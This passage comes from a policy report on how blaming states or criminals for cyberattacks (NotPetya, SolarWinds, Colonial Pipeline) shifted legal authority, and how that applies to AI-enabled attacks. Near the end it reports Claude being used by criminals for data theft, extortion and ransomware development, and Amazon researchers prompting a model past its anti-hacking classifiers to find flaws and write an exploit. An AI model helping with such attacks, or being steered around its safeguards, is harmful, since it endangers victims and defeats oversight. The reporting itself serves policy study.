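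This history gives some support to the idea that the culprit's identity matters, since Congress strengthened the military in response to election interference attributed to a foreign state. It fits less well with the idea that the size of the harm determines which institution gains power. NotPetya did far more measurable economic damage than fake social media accounts but was a smaller part of Congress's reasons. Blaming Russia does not always favour the military, though. The SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in 2020, mainly strengthened civilian agencies.

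### Merck and Mondelez against their insurers

Naming Russia also gave insurers a reason not to pay. Property policies have long excluded war, and those sold to Merck and Mondelez excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or sovereign power, in peacetime as well as wartime. An insurer could use the exclusion only if a government was behind the attack, and the February statements blamed one. Britain's defence secretary, quoted in Fortune (2018), said the world had entered "a new era of warfare".

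Mondelez said NotPetya had disabled 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops. Its insurer, Zurich, invoked the exclusion in June 2018, less than four months after the joint attribution. Mondelez sued in Illinois that October for $100 million. The companies settled in October 2022 on undisclosed terms, without a ruling on what the exclusion meant.

Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey after NotPetya infected some 40,000 of its computers and caused about $1.4 billion in losses. In December 2021 a trial judge ruled that the war exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. He reasoned that the insurers had kept the old wording for years while state-backed hacking became common, so Merck could fairly expect its meaning to be unchanged.

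An appeals court agreed in May 2023. By then some insurers had settled, and the rest were still disputing roughly $700 million. They argued that "hostile" could describe any government act done out of ill will. The court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a commercial company's accounting software, however malicious, was too far removed from military action to qualify. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

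Neither court rejected the governments' finding. Merck would have won under the courts' reading of the policy even if the Russian military had written the malware. The political attribution therefore did not decide legal responsibility, and the courts gained no new power by interpreting a contract.

Insurers rewrote the contracts. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members in August 2022 that stand-alone cyber policies starting or renewing from the end of March 2023 must exclude losses from war. They also had to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, and to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. (Merck had claimed under property policies, which this rule did not cover.)

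The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, published model clauses in November 2021 that made attribution depend mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. If it had not, the insurer could still rely on a reasonable inference from the evidence. The association later offered versions without the attribution language. A policyholder with the original clause could lose its cover partly because of a government announcement based on evidence it has never seen. This may be the most direct legal effect that the NotPetya dispute gave to political attribution, and it happened without legislation.

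### An AI attack blamed on a foreign military

Section 1642 has no expiry date. The version in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, which includes laws up to December 2024, still names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no change to Section 1642, though it covers only selected parts of the latest defence act. That act bars the use of funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's leader, which should make the gains of 2018 harder to undo. It also restricts the Defense Department's use of AI systems from the same four countries.

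The list of four matters less than it used to. A December 2022 law lets the president authorise Cyber Command to respond to an ongoing campaign by any "foreign power" against the US government or critical infrastructure. A year later Congress authorised military cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations, in support of other agencies, so blaming criminals does not automatically keep the military out.

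Suppose the White House blamed Chinese military intelligence for the hospital attack. China is on the list, but one night's attack is not obviously an ongoing campaign. The president would probably need to connect it with other intrusions, and might cite a precedent such as GTG-1002. Anthropic's finding would not be enough alone, since section 1642 requires a determination by the president and the Secretary of Defense. The use of a Chinese open-weight model would be even weaker evidence.

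Suppose instead that a foreign military had sent the agents against a target in its own region and they had spread to American hospitals without being told to. Governments would probably still blame the sender, as they blamed Russia for NotPetya. The White House called that attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and did not claim that Russia had meant to hit Merck. It is much less clear whether such an accident would count as a campaign against the American people.

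Location would also limit Cyber Command, because section 1642 and the 2022 law allow action only in *foreign* cyberspace, and the agents in the hospital case ran on rented servers in Virginia. Cyber Command could act against the operators' computers abroad, but neither law would let it shut down the Virginia servers or make the American developer hand over its reasoning records. The FBI would have to get warrants for that. Blaming a foreign military would let Cyber Command counterattack, but companies would still hold most of the evidence.

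Some of the military's AI and cyber role is growing without any such finding. Tucker (2026) reports in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* that the White House has authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would create a Defense Department programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents. If it passes, the department will collect records of AI failures regardless of who caused them.

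The hospitals would have reason to worry about the White House's announcement. Losing nine hospitals for six days probably does not impair the American state's ability to function, so the exclusion that Lloyd's requires should not apply. But if the same agents had hit several hundred hospitals, an insurer could seriously argue that the attack did impair the state, and the announcement, which was meant to pressure Beijing, would become evidence against the victims' claims.

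## Why did the SolarWinds espionage finding strengthen civilian agencies?

In December 2020 American officials learned that intruders had been inside federal networks for months. Like the NotPetya attackers, they had used a tampered update to a trusted program, and the government again blamed Russia. But this time CISA, a civilian agency, gained the most. The intruders had spied without destroying anything, so the United States had weak grounds for a military response and an obvious reason to repair its own networks. Congress had also written much of CISA's new authority before the hack became public.

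### The tampered update

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019. They first inserted test code into Orion, then in February 2020 added a backdoor, code that lets an outsider into a machine. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped the backdoor in updates from late March to early June.

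The backdoor did nothing on a customer's machine for about two weeks, to avoid detection. It then collected information about the system and contacted the intruders' servers, and the intruders decided which customers were worth pursuing. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders pursued fewer than 100 of them, but that group included nine federal agencies, among them the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent.

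FireEye, a private security firm, gave the first warning after finding evidence of the campaign in November. The hack became public on 13 December, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion.

### Naming Russia in two steps

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo publicly blamed Russia on 18 December. The White House had a statement ready that day calling Russia "the main actor", but officials were told at the last minute to stand down, according to an Associated Press account in Scroll.in's *Donald Trump downplays cyberattacks on US agencies, claims China responsible for hacks*. The next day President Trump tweeted that the media had exaggerated the hack and that "it may be China (it may!)", quoted in Fortune's *Faced with massive suspected Russian cyber-attack on the U.S. government* (2020).

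The FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first formal finding on 5 January 2021. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) described the intruders as "likely Russian in origin" and the operation as "an intelligence gathering effort". The statement did not mention China. On 15 April, officials in the new Biden administration attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in that finding (White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021)).

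Attribution therefore took about three weeks for a hedged finding and four months for a named organisation. CISA told agencies to disconnect Orion before any official publicly named a culprit. Its role in the response did not depend on who the culprit was, because a 2016 presidential directive had already divided the work. The FBI led the investigation, CISA led the effort to help victims secure their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinated intelligence, with support from the NSA.

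If Trump had been right that China was behind SolarWinds, the United States would probably have punished a different country, but the same agencies would have handled the cleanup, judging by the response to a second hack a few months later. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers, and the White House later blamed people linked to China's Ministry of State Security. GAO found that the same four agencies formed the same kind of coordinating group as they had for SolarWinds, and CISA again issued an emergency directive.

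### Why spying led to repairs

Some politicians wanted a much harsher response. Senator Dick Durbin called the hack "virtually a declaration of war", and Senator Marco Rubio wanted retaliation that went beyond sanctions. Just Security's *Russia's SolarWinds Operation and International Law*, by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, cites both senators' remarks and examines what the law allowed.

The United States could not invoke self-defence, which requires an armed attack, because the hack had caused no injury, physical damage or permanent loss of function. It also could not take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may use to stop another state's illegal conduct, because espionage does not in itself violate international law. Schmitt concluded that the United States could still take unfriendly but lawful steps such as imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats.

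Hypocrisy was also a problem. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, whom Schmitt quotes, noted that the American government hacks foreign networks on a huge scale every day. In an article excerpted by the Atlantic Council, the scholar Erica Borghard recalled how mildly James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, had reacted in 2015 when China stole the personnel records of millions of federal employees.

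An article in Lawfare took the opposite view, that the hack was a cause for war if the American government said it was. That is arguable because the law is unsettled and states help to make it by how they interpret it. But the government would have been proposing a rule that its own spies constantly break. It denounced the operation and imposed sanctions but, as *Not Illegal* observes, never called the operation illegal.

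Calling the SolarWinds compromise espionage was partly a choice of emphasis. According to GAO, the same access would have let the intruders do far more destructive things. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said that a compromise on this scale was "more than a single incident of espionage" because it could become disruptive (Eichensehr (2021), in *SolarWinds*). An administration that wanted a military response could have based its case on the damage the intruders were able to do.

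Biden instead expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American financial institutions from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. The measures were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election. The sanctions order gave the Treasury new powers that officials said they were not yet using. The Treasury relied heavily on the order after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Unlike CISA's gains, the Treasury's new powers depended on blaming Russia.

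The military's actions are less clear. An official said parts of the response would "remain unseen", so a secret cyber operation is possible. Cyber Command also had less need to ask Congress for new authority, since section 1642 already covered Russia.

A reporter on the April call asked whether the government would change how it buys software. An official replied that defence had two parts, "them and us", and that the question was about "us". The nine compromised agencies were already adding encryption, stronger log-ins and better monitoring. This was work for civilian agencies, and it would have been needed whoever the intruders were.

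### What the civilian agencies gained

| Gain | Under way before 13 December 2020? | Connection to SolarWinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA may hunt for intruders on civilian agencies' networks without their permission | Yes | None in the drafting |
| CISA may issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems | Yes | None in the drafting |
| A National Cyber Director in the White House | Yes | None in the drafting |
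| $650 million for CISA | No | Direct |
| Executive Order 14028 | No | One of its causes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | SolarWinds was meant to be its first case |

The first three come from the defence act for fiscal 2021. They began as recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created in the 2018 act that also strengthened Cyber Command. The commission traced 27 provisions of the fiscal 2021 act to its own proposals (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). Negotiators released the final text on 3 December, ten days before the hack became public (Senate Republican Policy Committee, *National Defense Authorization Act for FY2021, Conference Report*, 2020).

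Trump then vetoed the act over unrelated disputes, including one about social media companies' legal protections. The Senate had approved the act by 84 votes to 13 two days before the SolarWinds disclosure, and overrode the veto by 81 to 13 on 1 January (LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*). This rough comparison suggests that the disclosure did not increase support for the act, at least in the Senate.

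The hunting power changed who controls federal networks. CISA could now look for threats "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The U.S. National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). The subpoena power gave CISA compulsory access to some private information, but only to find out who owned a vulnerable system and warn them.

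The money has a much clearer link to the hack. President Biden signed a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief act in March 2021, and its one cybersecurity provision was funding for CISA to respond to SolarWinds, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* (2026). CISA got $650 million, about a third of what it normally received in a year. DeRusha (2021), then the government's chief information security officer, told senators that the money would pay for better monitoring of federal networks and incident response. The act also put $1 billion into a fund for modernising government technology, which had typically received $25 million per budget cycle (Cybersecurity Dive, 2021), though Biden had asked for $9 billion.

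Congress approved this money after the January finding but before the government named the SVR. That hedged attribution was evidently enough for Congress, which may not have needed one at all.

The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) followed on 12 May. SolarWinds was only part of what prompted the order, but its contents closely match the hack's lessons. Investigators had struggled because agencies kept different amounts of data about activity on their networks, so the order began the process of setting common rules for keeping logs and required agencies to give those logs to CISA and the FBI on request. It also told agencies to give CISA detailed security data and to install software that watches individual machines for intruders. After an incident, CISA would review the agency's response before anyone declared the incident over.

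The order's opening policy statement names no foreign country. The order also kept the existing division between civilian and military networks, with CISA responsible for civilian networks and the NSA for national security systems.

The order gave CISA less power over private companies. It said that the government's technology suppliers must promptly report incidents affecting their products, and it proposed a three-day limit for the most severe. But this depended on new contract terms, which were still in draft when Biden left office in January 2025. If AI agents broke into a federal agency today, CISA could hunt for them there and get the agency's logs, but the order would not give it the reasoning records of a developer that sells nothing to the government.

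The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board and told it to review SolarWinds first. The board never conducted that review, for reasons that experts told ProPublica remain unclear. ProPublica argued that a full public account would have been devastating for Microsoft, which had long known about a flaw connected with the hack and declined to fix it. Naming the SVR had established who was spying, but the board never publicly reported which companies had made the spying easy.

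### The fraud case against SolarWinds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors by overstating SolarWinds' security and presenting known weaknesses as hypothetical risks. It also argued that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls, the checks a company uses to keep its books accurate and its assets safe. *SEC Enforcement* (2025) describes the case as notable for that argument and for the decision to charge a security chief.

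If the court had accepted the accounting argument, the SEC could have policed computer security at every listed company without asking Congress for a new law. The judge rejected the argument in July 2024 because he read the rules as covering only financial accounting, and he dismissed most of the other claims. The SEC could continue only with a narrow fraud claim about a statement on SolarWinds' website describing its security practices.

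The two sides told the court in July 2025 they had reached a settlement in principle. In November the SEC dropped the entire case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) said only that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion". *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, noted that the filing did not explain what had changed since July. New leadership at the SEC under Trump is a plausible explanation, but the July 2024 ruling had already left the SEC with little to win in the case.

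Security professionals had feared that the case would discourage them from writing down weaknesses, because a regulator could later use those records against them (American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*). An AI developer's staff could reasonably have the same fear about recording a model's misbehaviour in testing.

### How much of it lasted

CISA's gains in staff and money have largely been reversed. Nearly 1,000 employees left or lost their jobs after Trump returned to office in January 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The White House wants a further budget cut that is larger than the whole SolarWinds payment and could mean another 900 layoffs (Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). The acting director has announced plans to hire 300 people,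 which is hard to reconcile with the budget. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration.

None of this was a response to SolarWinds. Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* that the White House was still angry about what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views. An agency can make gains after one incident and lose them in an unrelated dispute.

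The legal powers have held up better. The hunting and subpoena powers and the National Cyber Director's office are in statute, so a president cannot abolish them by order, although CISA needs skilled people to do the hunting. Executive Order 14028, issued in 2021, had less protection because a later president could revoke it. Biden built on it with another order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2025, Trump removed parts of Biden's later order but left the 2021 order in place. The review board, which also depended on the executive branch, lost its members in January 2025.

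CISA still has a role in frontier AI. The Brennan Center reported in June 2026 that CISA, the NSA and the Treasury are jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests of AI models. The NSA had lost senior leaders in a political purge but largely escaped the steep cuts that CISA suffered.

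## Who gained authority when criminals were blamed for Colonial Pipeline?

In May 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company led to fuel shortages across the eastern United States. The FBI tied the attack to a criminal group within three days, but law enforcement gained less new authority than two civilian security agencies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, imposed binding rules on pipeline companies that month. In 2022 Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the power to require private companies to report incidents, over the FBI's objections.

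### The shutdown and the accusation

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial's chief executive told the Senate that an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network just before 5 a.m. on 7 May (Blount, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). By 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy* (2021) noted that the attack did not target the systems that control the pipeline. Colonial itself stopped the fuel because it feared the malware would spread to those systems.

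The company paid about 75 bitcoins the next day and began restarting the pipeline on 12 May. It believed the attackers had got in through an old remote-access profile that nobody was supposed to be using.

The extortion, the neglected profile, the company's own caution and drivers' panic buying all contributed to the shortages. In May 2022 one regulator, the federal pipeline safety agency, proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, partly because it thought the company had prepared badly for a manual restart. But in public, the government mainly blamed the criminals.

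Colonial called the FBI on the first morning. On 10 May the FBI (2021) confirmed that "the Darkside ransomware is responsible" but did not say who had used it. Monaco explained in *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack* that DarkSide's developers sold or leased their ransomware to other criminals for a fee or a share of the proceeds. The group hinted that one of these affiliates was to blame (Bloomberg Government, *Colonial Hacker Group Seeks to Shift Blame for Ransomware*, 2021).

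Three days later, in *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident*, Biden (2021) said that the criminals probably lived in Russia but that the Russian government was not involved. Asked if he was confident about that, he cited the FBI's report. The FBI therefore had a good deal of influence over the finding about the Russian government as well as the criminal case.

The White House chose the Department of Energy to lead the wider response because the urgent problem was moving fuel.

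### What the Justice Department gained

The Justice Department had already created its ransomware task force before the attack, in April 2021, after what an internal memo called "the worst year to date for ransomware attacks" (TechTarget's *DOJ creates ransomware task force to combat digital extortion*).

The Colonial case gave the task force an early success. On 7 June the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the bitcoins paid as ransom. *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* describes how investigators followed the money through Bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI had the private key, which works roughly like a password. The announcement did not explain how the FBI got the key. The department recovered about 85% of the bitcoins but only about half of the $4.4 million ransom, because bitcoin's price had fallen. The department used a judge's warrant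 and existing forfeiture laws to make the seizure.

The clearest gain in authority after the attack was within the Justice Department. *Guidance Regarding Investigations and Cases Related to Ransomware and Digital Extortion* (2021), a 3 June memo from the deputy attorney general to all federal prosecutors, cited Colonial. It required prosecutors to notify the department's computer crime section in Washington when they opened a ransomware case, when the case changed significantly, and when they learned of any attack in their district. The same rules covered cases against the services that ransomware gangs rely on, such as cryptocurrency exchanges and hosting companies that ignore complaints. A senior official told Reuters that the department had used this model for terrorism but "never with ransomware" (quoted in Axios, *DOJ to treat ransomware attacks with similar priority as terrorism*,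 2021).

The memo moved control from local prosecutors to headquarters. It gave the department no new power over anyone outside it.

### The pipeline directives

Before the attack, TSA only advised pipeline companies on cybersecurity. Its 2018 guidelines did "not impose requirements on any person or company". When a reporter asked on 13 May how the government would hold companies accountable, Biden said he could not dictate their cybersecurity.

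For pipelines, his administration could. Federal law lets TSA issue emergency directives without public notice or comment, provided that a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies them within 90 days. TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 27 May, twenty days after the attack. The National Security Archive (2021) published the text, which required companies that TSA had designated as critical to:

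- report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours (later extended to 24);
- name a coordinator whom TSA and CISA could reach at any hour;
- compare their defences with TSA's recommendations, and report any gaps and plans to fix them.

A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware and a recovery plan. Operators objected, and TSA later gave them more freedom to choose their methods. But they still need TSA's approval for their plans, and TSA officials may inspect and test their systems, according to The Record.

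TSA's rules were the first national cybersecurity requirements for pipelines, and they are the best evidence that the Colonial attack itself strengthened an institution. TSA already had the emergency power to issue them but had not used it to regulate pipeline companies' cybersecurity. The rules let TSA compel companies to provide information and gave it practical control over how they protect themselves.

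TSA has kept the authority it gained, even though the directives expire after about a year unless it renews them. It proposed permanent rules in November 2024, but a January 2026 notice summarised by PolicyRisk (2026) shows that it was still relying on the directives. TSA first used this emergency power after a crime, and the stated reasons for it have since changed more than the rules. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) justifies the directives partly by the ability of China, Russia and Iran to attack infrastructure, and says that attackers have begun testing AI-developed malware.

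### CIRCIA and the FBI's defeat

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Biden signed on 15 March 2022, extended compulsory reporting to many other industries. It requires companies to tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena companies that fail to report (ITPro's *US law passed forcing companies to report cyber attacks, ransomware payments*).

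The FBI wanted to receive the reports at the same time as CISA, but the Senate's bill would have had CISA pass them on within 24 hours. FBI Director Christopher Wray and Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco opposed the bill, saying it had "serious flaws" and would make the country "less safe", according to Crime and Justice News' *Biden Appointees Split on Cyber Security Bill; Passage Likely*. The White House backed the bill despite their objections.

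The FBI kept some access to the reports. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2022), the FBI could use information from them to investigate crimes and obtain warrants, but could not attach a report to a warrant application or submit it as evidence at trial. That restriction makes sense if the aim is to get companies to report, since a victim may hold back if its account could later appear in court.

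Kern's *Cyber Agency Resists Regulator Role as Bills Aim to Expand Power* reported in 2021 that CISA was reluctant to become a regulator. Its director preferred to stress partnership with companies. This reluctance suggests that agencies don't simply use incidents to get what they already want, since in that case CISA should have been the one lobbying for this law.

Colonial was also only one of the law's causes. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to SolarWinds and Colonial, and says Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. Legislators were responding to Russian spies, criminals and a possible war at once, so it is hard to say how much the criminals contributed.

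More than five years after the Colonial attack, CISA has had little use of its new power, and most private companies still have no duty to report incidents to it. CIRCIA's reporting duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule, and the agency missed the October 2025 deadline. It sent a rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many companies had asked for a narrower scope and fewer overlapping duties, but the final text is not public.

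### Cyber Command and Moscow

Blaming criminals did not prevent military action either. On 13 May, Biden said he was not ruling out retaliatory cyberattacks on the criminals. In October 2021, according to the *Washington Post*, Cyber Command diverted traffic from the website of REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware group that had attacked the meat company JBS and the software firm Kaseya. REvil went offline soon afterwards.

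General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, confirmed that December that the military had acted against ransomware groups. He told the *New York Times* that nine months earlier the government had seen ransomware as a matter for law enforcement, but the Colonial and JBS attacks had shown that criminals could affect critical infrastructure. His account slightly overstates the change, because Cyber Command had reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a criminal network often used to deliver ransomware, before the 2020 election. Still, the Colonial attack seems to have made such operations a regular rather than occasional part of the work of Cyber Command, which took them on without a new statute.

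By Nakasone's reasoning, the target mattered more than the culprit. The same is true of TSA's directives, since TSA would have had much the same reason to regulate pipelines if Russian intelligence had shut one down. The finding that criminals were responsible mattered more for diplomacy, because it let Biden press Russia to make arrests without accusing the Russian government of the attack.

At the Geneva summit in June 2021, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to cyberattacks. He raised the issue again by phone in July, after the Kaseya attack. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged REvil members, and an American official said that one of them was behind the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and the cooperation collapsed. The pressure had produced some arrests, but its success depended entirely on Moscow's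 willingness to help.

### When the criminal's tool is a commercial AI model

Executive Order 14409's instruction to prioritise cases of AI-enabled hacking repeats part of the Justice Department's 2021 response. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing laws against computer fraud, wire fraud and identity offences. Like the 2021 memo, the instruction changes what prosecutors work on but not their legal powers. It also covers other crimes committed through hacking, but apparently not AI-written scams that involve no hacking.

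In August 2025, Anthropic described two cases that show how such crimes are discovered. In one, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped choose which data to take, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the extortion notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a tool to detect similar behaviour and gave technical evidence to the authorities.

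In the other case, a seller based in Britain who seemed unable to write ransomware alone used Claude to develop it, then offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic banned that account too. The seller's business resembled DarkSide's, except that a lawful company supplied part of the expertise.

Anthropic's report named neither criminal, and no agency appears to have gained a new power from either case. The company investigated both cases and imposed the first penalty in each. It responded similarly to GTG-1002, which it blamed on the Chinese state, so its first steps did not depend on whether the culprit was a criminal or a state.

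DarkSide's developers were criminals who profited from the attacks, and the FBI had to work against them. A commercial AI developer can cut off a customer's access within minutes and give investigators the prompts in response to a warrant. This should make prosecution easier, but it also makes the police depend on a company to notice and report the crime. The June order does not require developers to do so.

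Cutting off access also has drawbacks. It warns the criminal and ends the flow of evidence, so investigators might sometimes prefer to keep watching, while victims would want the attack to stop immediately. The criminal can also open another account or switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off remotely. And because a developer can cut off a customer, victims will ask why it did not do so sooner, and a criminal case could become a negligence claim against the developer.

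If a ransomware gang had sent the agents into the nine hospitals, new rules might apply to the hospitals before they applied to the developer. TSA was able to act within twenty days because Congress had already given it emergency power over transport security. No federal agency has a comparable general power to set security rules for AI developers. CIRCIA would probably not make up for this, because it covers incidents that a company suffers on its own systems. The hospitals might have to report the attack to CISA, but the developer whose model carried it out might not.

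## Which legal powers over AI depend on a finding of foreign threat?

Several of the president's strongest powers over American companies apply only when a threat comes from abroad. The main one comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The government can easily find a foreign threat, which need not be an attack. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a separate export law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two most powerful models, citing a risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain them. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days.

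### Emergency economic powers

Before IEEPA, presidents relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies. In the 1970s congressional investigators discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, and Congress passed IEEPA to set tighter conditions. A president has to take three steps:

1. Identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy. Its source must be "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", in the words of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*.
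2. Declare a national emergency over that threat.
3. Issue orders that block or restrict transactions. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, these can cover property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", if the property or the person dealing in it is under American jurisdiction.

The president does not need permission from Congress or a court, but the act requires an immediate report to Congress that names any countries the measures target, followed by an update every six months.

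IEEPA also lets the president compel anyone to hand over records about a covered transaction. Cyber Command gained no power to compel information in 2018, and Executive Order 14409 provides none. If the Treasury had sanctioned the foreign officers who rented the servers in the hospital case, it could probably demand the cloud company's contracts and payment records without a warrant.

A separate power depends much more on attribution. If a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked the United States, the president can confiscate the property of any foreigner who planned, authorised, aided or took part in the attack. The president must determine who was involved. IEEPA does not define an attack, so it is unclear whether wiping a hospital's backups would count.

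Presidents can renew national emergencies every year, although emergencies are supposed to be temporary. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, found that presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024 and that 39 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency only with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

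An important exemption for AI bars the president from using the act to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", whatever the format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. A developer could argue that a model's answers are information too. The exemption leaves out some material under export controls, but it defines that material by citing two sections of law that Congress repealed in 2018, which makes it harder to say how far the exemption protects an AI model.

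### Hackers, foreign technology and cloud customers

Three presidential orders apply IEEPA to computing, and each uses the foreign element differently.

President Obama signed the cyber sanctions order, Executive Order 13694, in April 2015. It lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people behind serious hacking from abroad, and Obama used an amended version against Russia's GRU in December 2016. The order originally covered "any person", but President Trump narrowed it to "any foreign person" in June 2025, so the Treasury could sanction the officers behind the front company in the hospital case but not the man in Ohio.

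Executive Order 13873, from May 2019, lets the Commerce Department ban transactions in information technology with links to a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The order could plausibly cover a Chinese AI model on American servers. It is a poor fit for an American model with foreign users, because its purpose was to keep dangerous products out of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

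In January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce proposed a rule three years later but had not finished it when President Biden left office. Such a rule might help investigators find out who rented the Virginia servers, but a front company registered in Delaware could pass as an American customer. Cloud companies would also have to check every customer to learn which ones are foreign.

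### What the tariff ruling changed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority examined the power to "regulate" imports. "Regulate" does not normally include taxation, and none of the verbs around it in the statute (such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit") lets the president raise money.

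The decision did not affect sanctions under IEEPA. The majority described the statute's other verbs as covering "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A president therefore could not use IEEPA to tax foreign use of an American model, but could still try to prohibit that use, subject to the statute's exemption for information.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* also did not narrow what counts as a foreign threat. According to the syllabus, Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and over trade deficits, calling both "unusual and extraordinary." The justices did not decide whether a persistent trade deficit fits that description.

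Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. That part of the opinion is not binding, but a company fighting a broad AI shutdown would surely quote it, particularly the principle that courts should be skeptical when the executive claims to find new powers in old statutes.

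### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

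Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about this.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect without public rulemaking. Commerce had regularly sent these letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the one to Anthropic was far broader.

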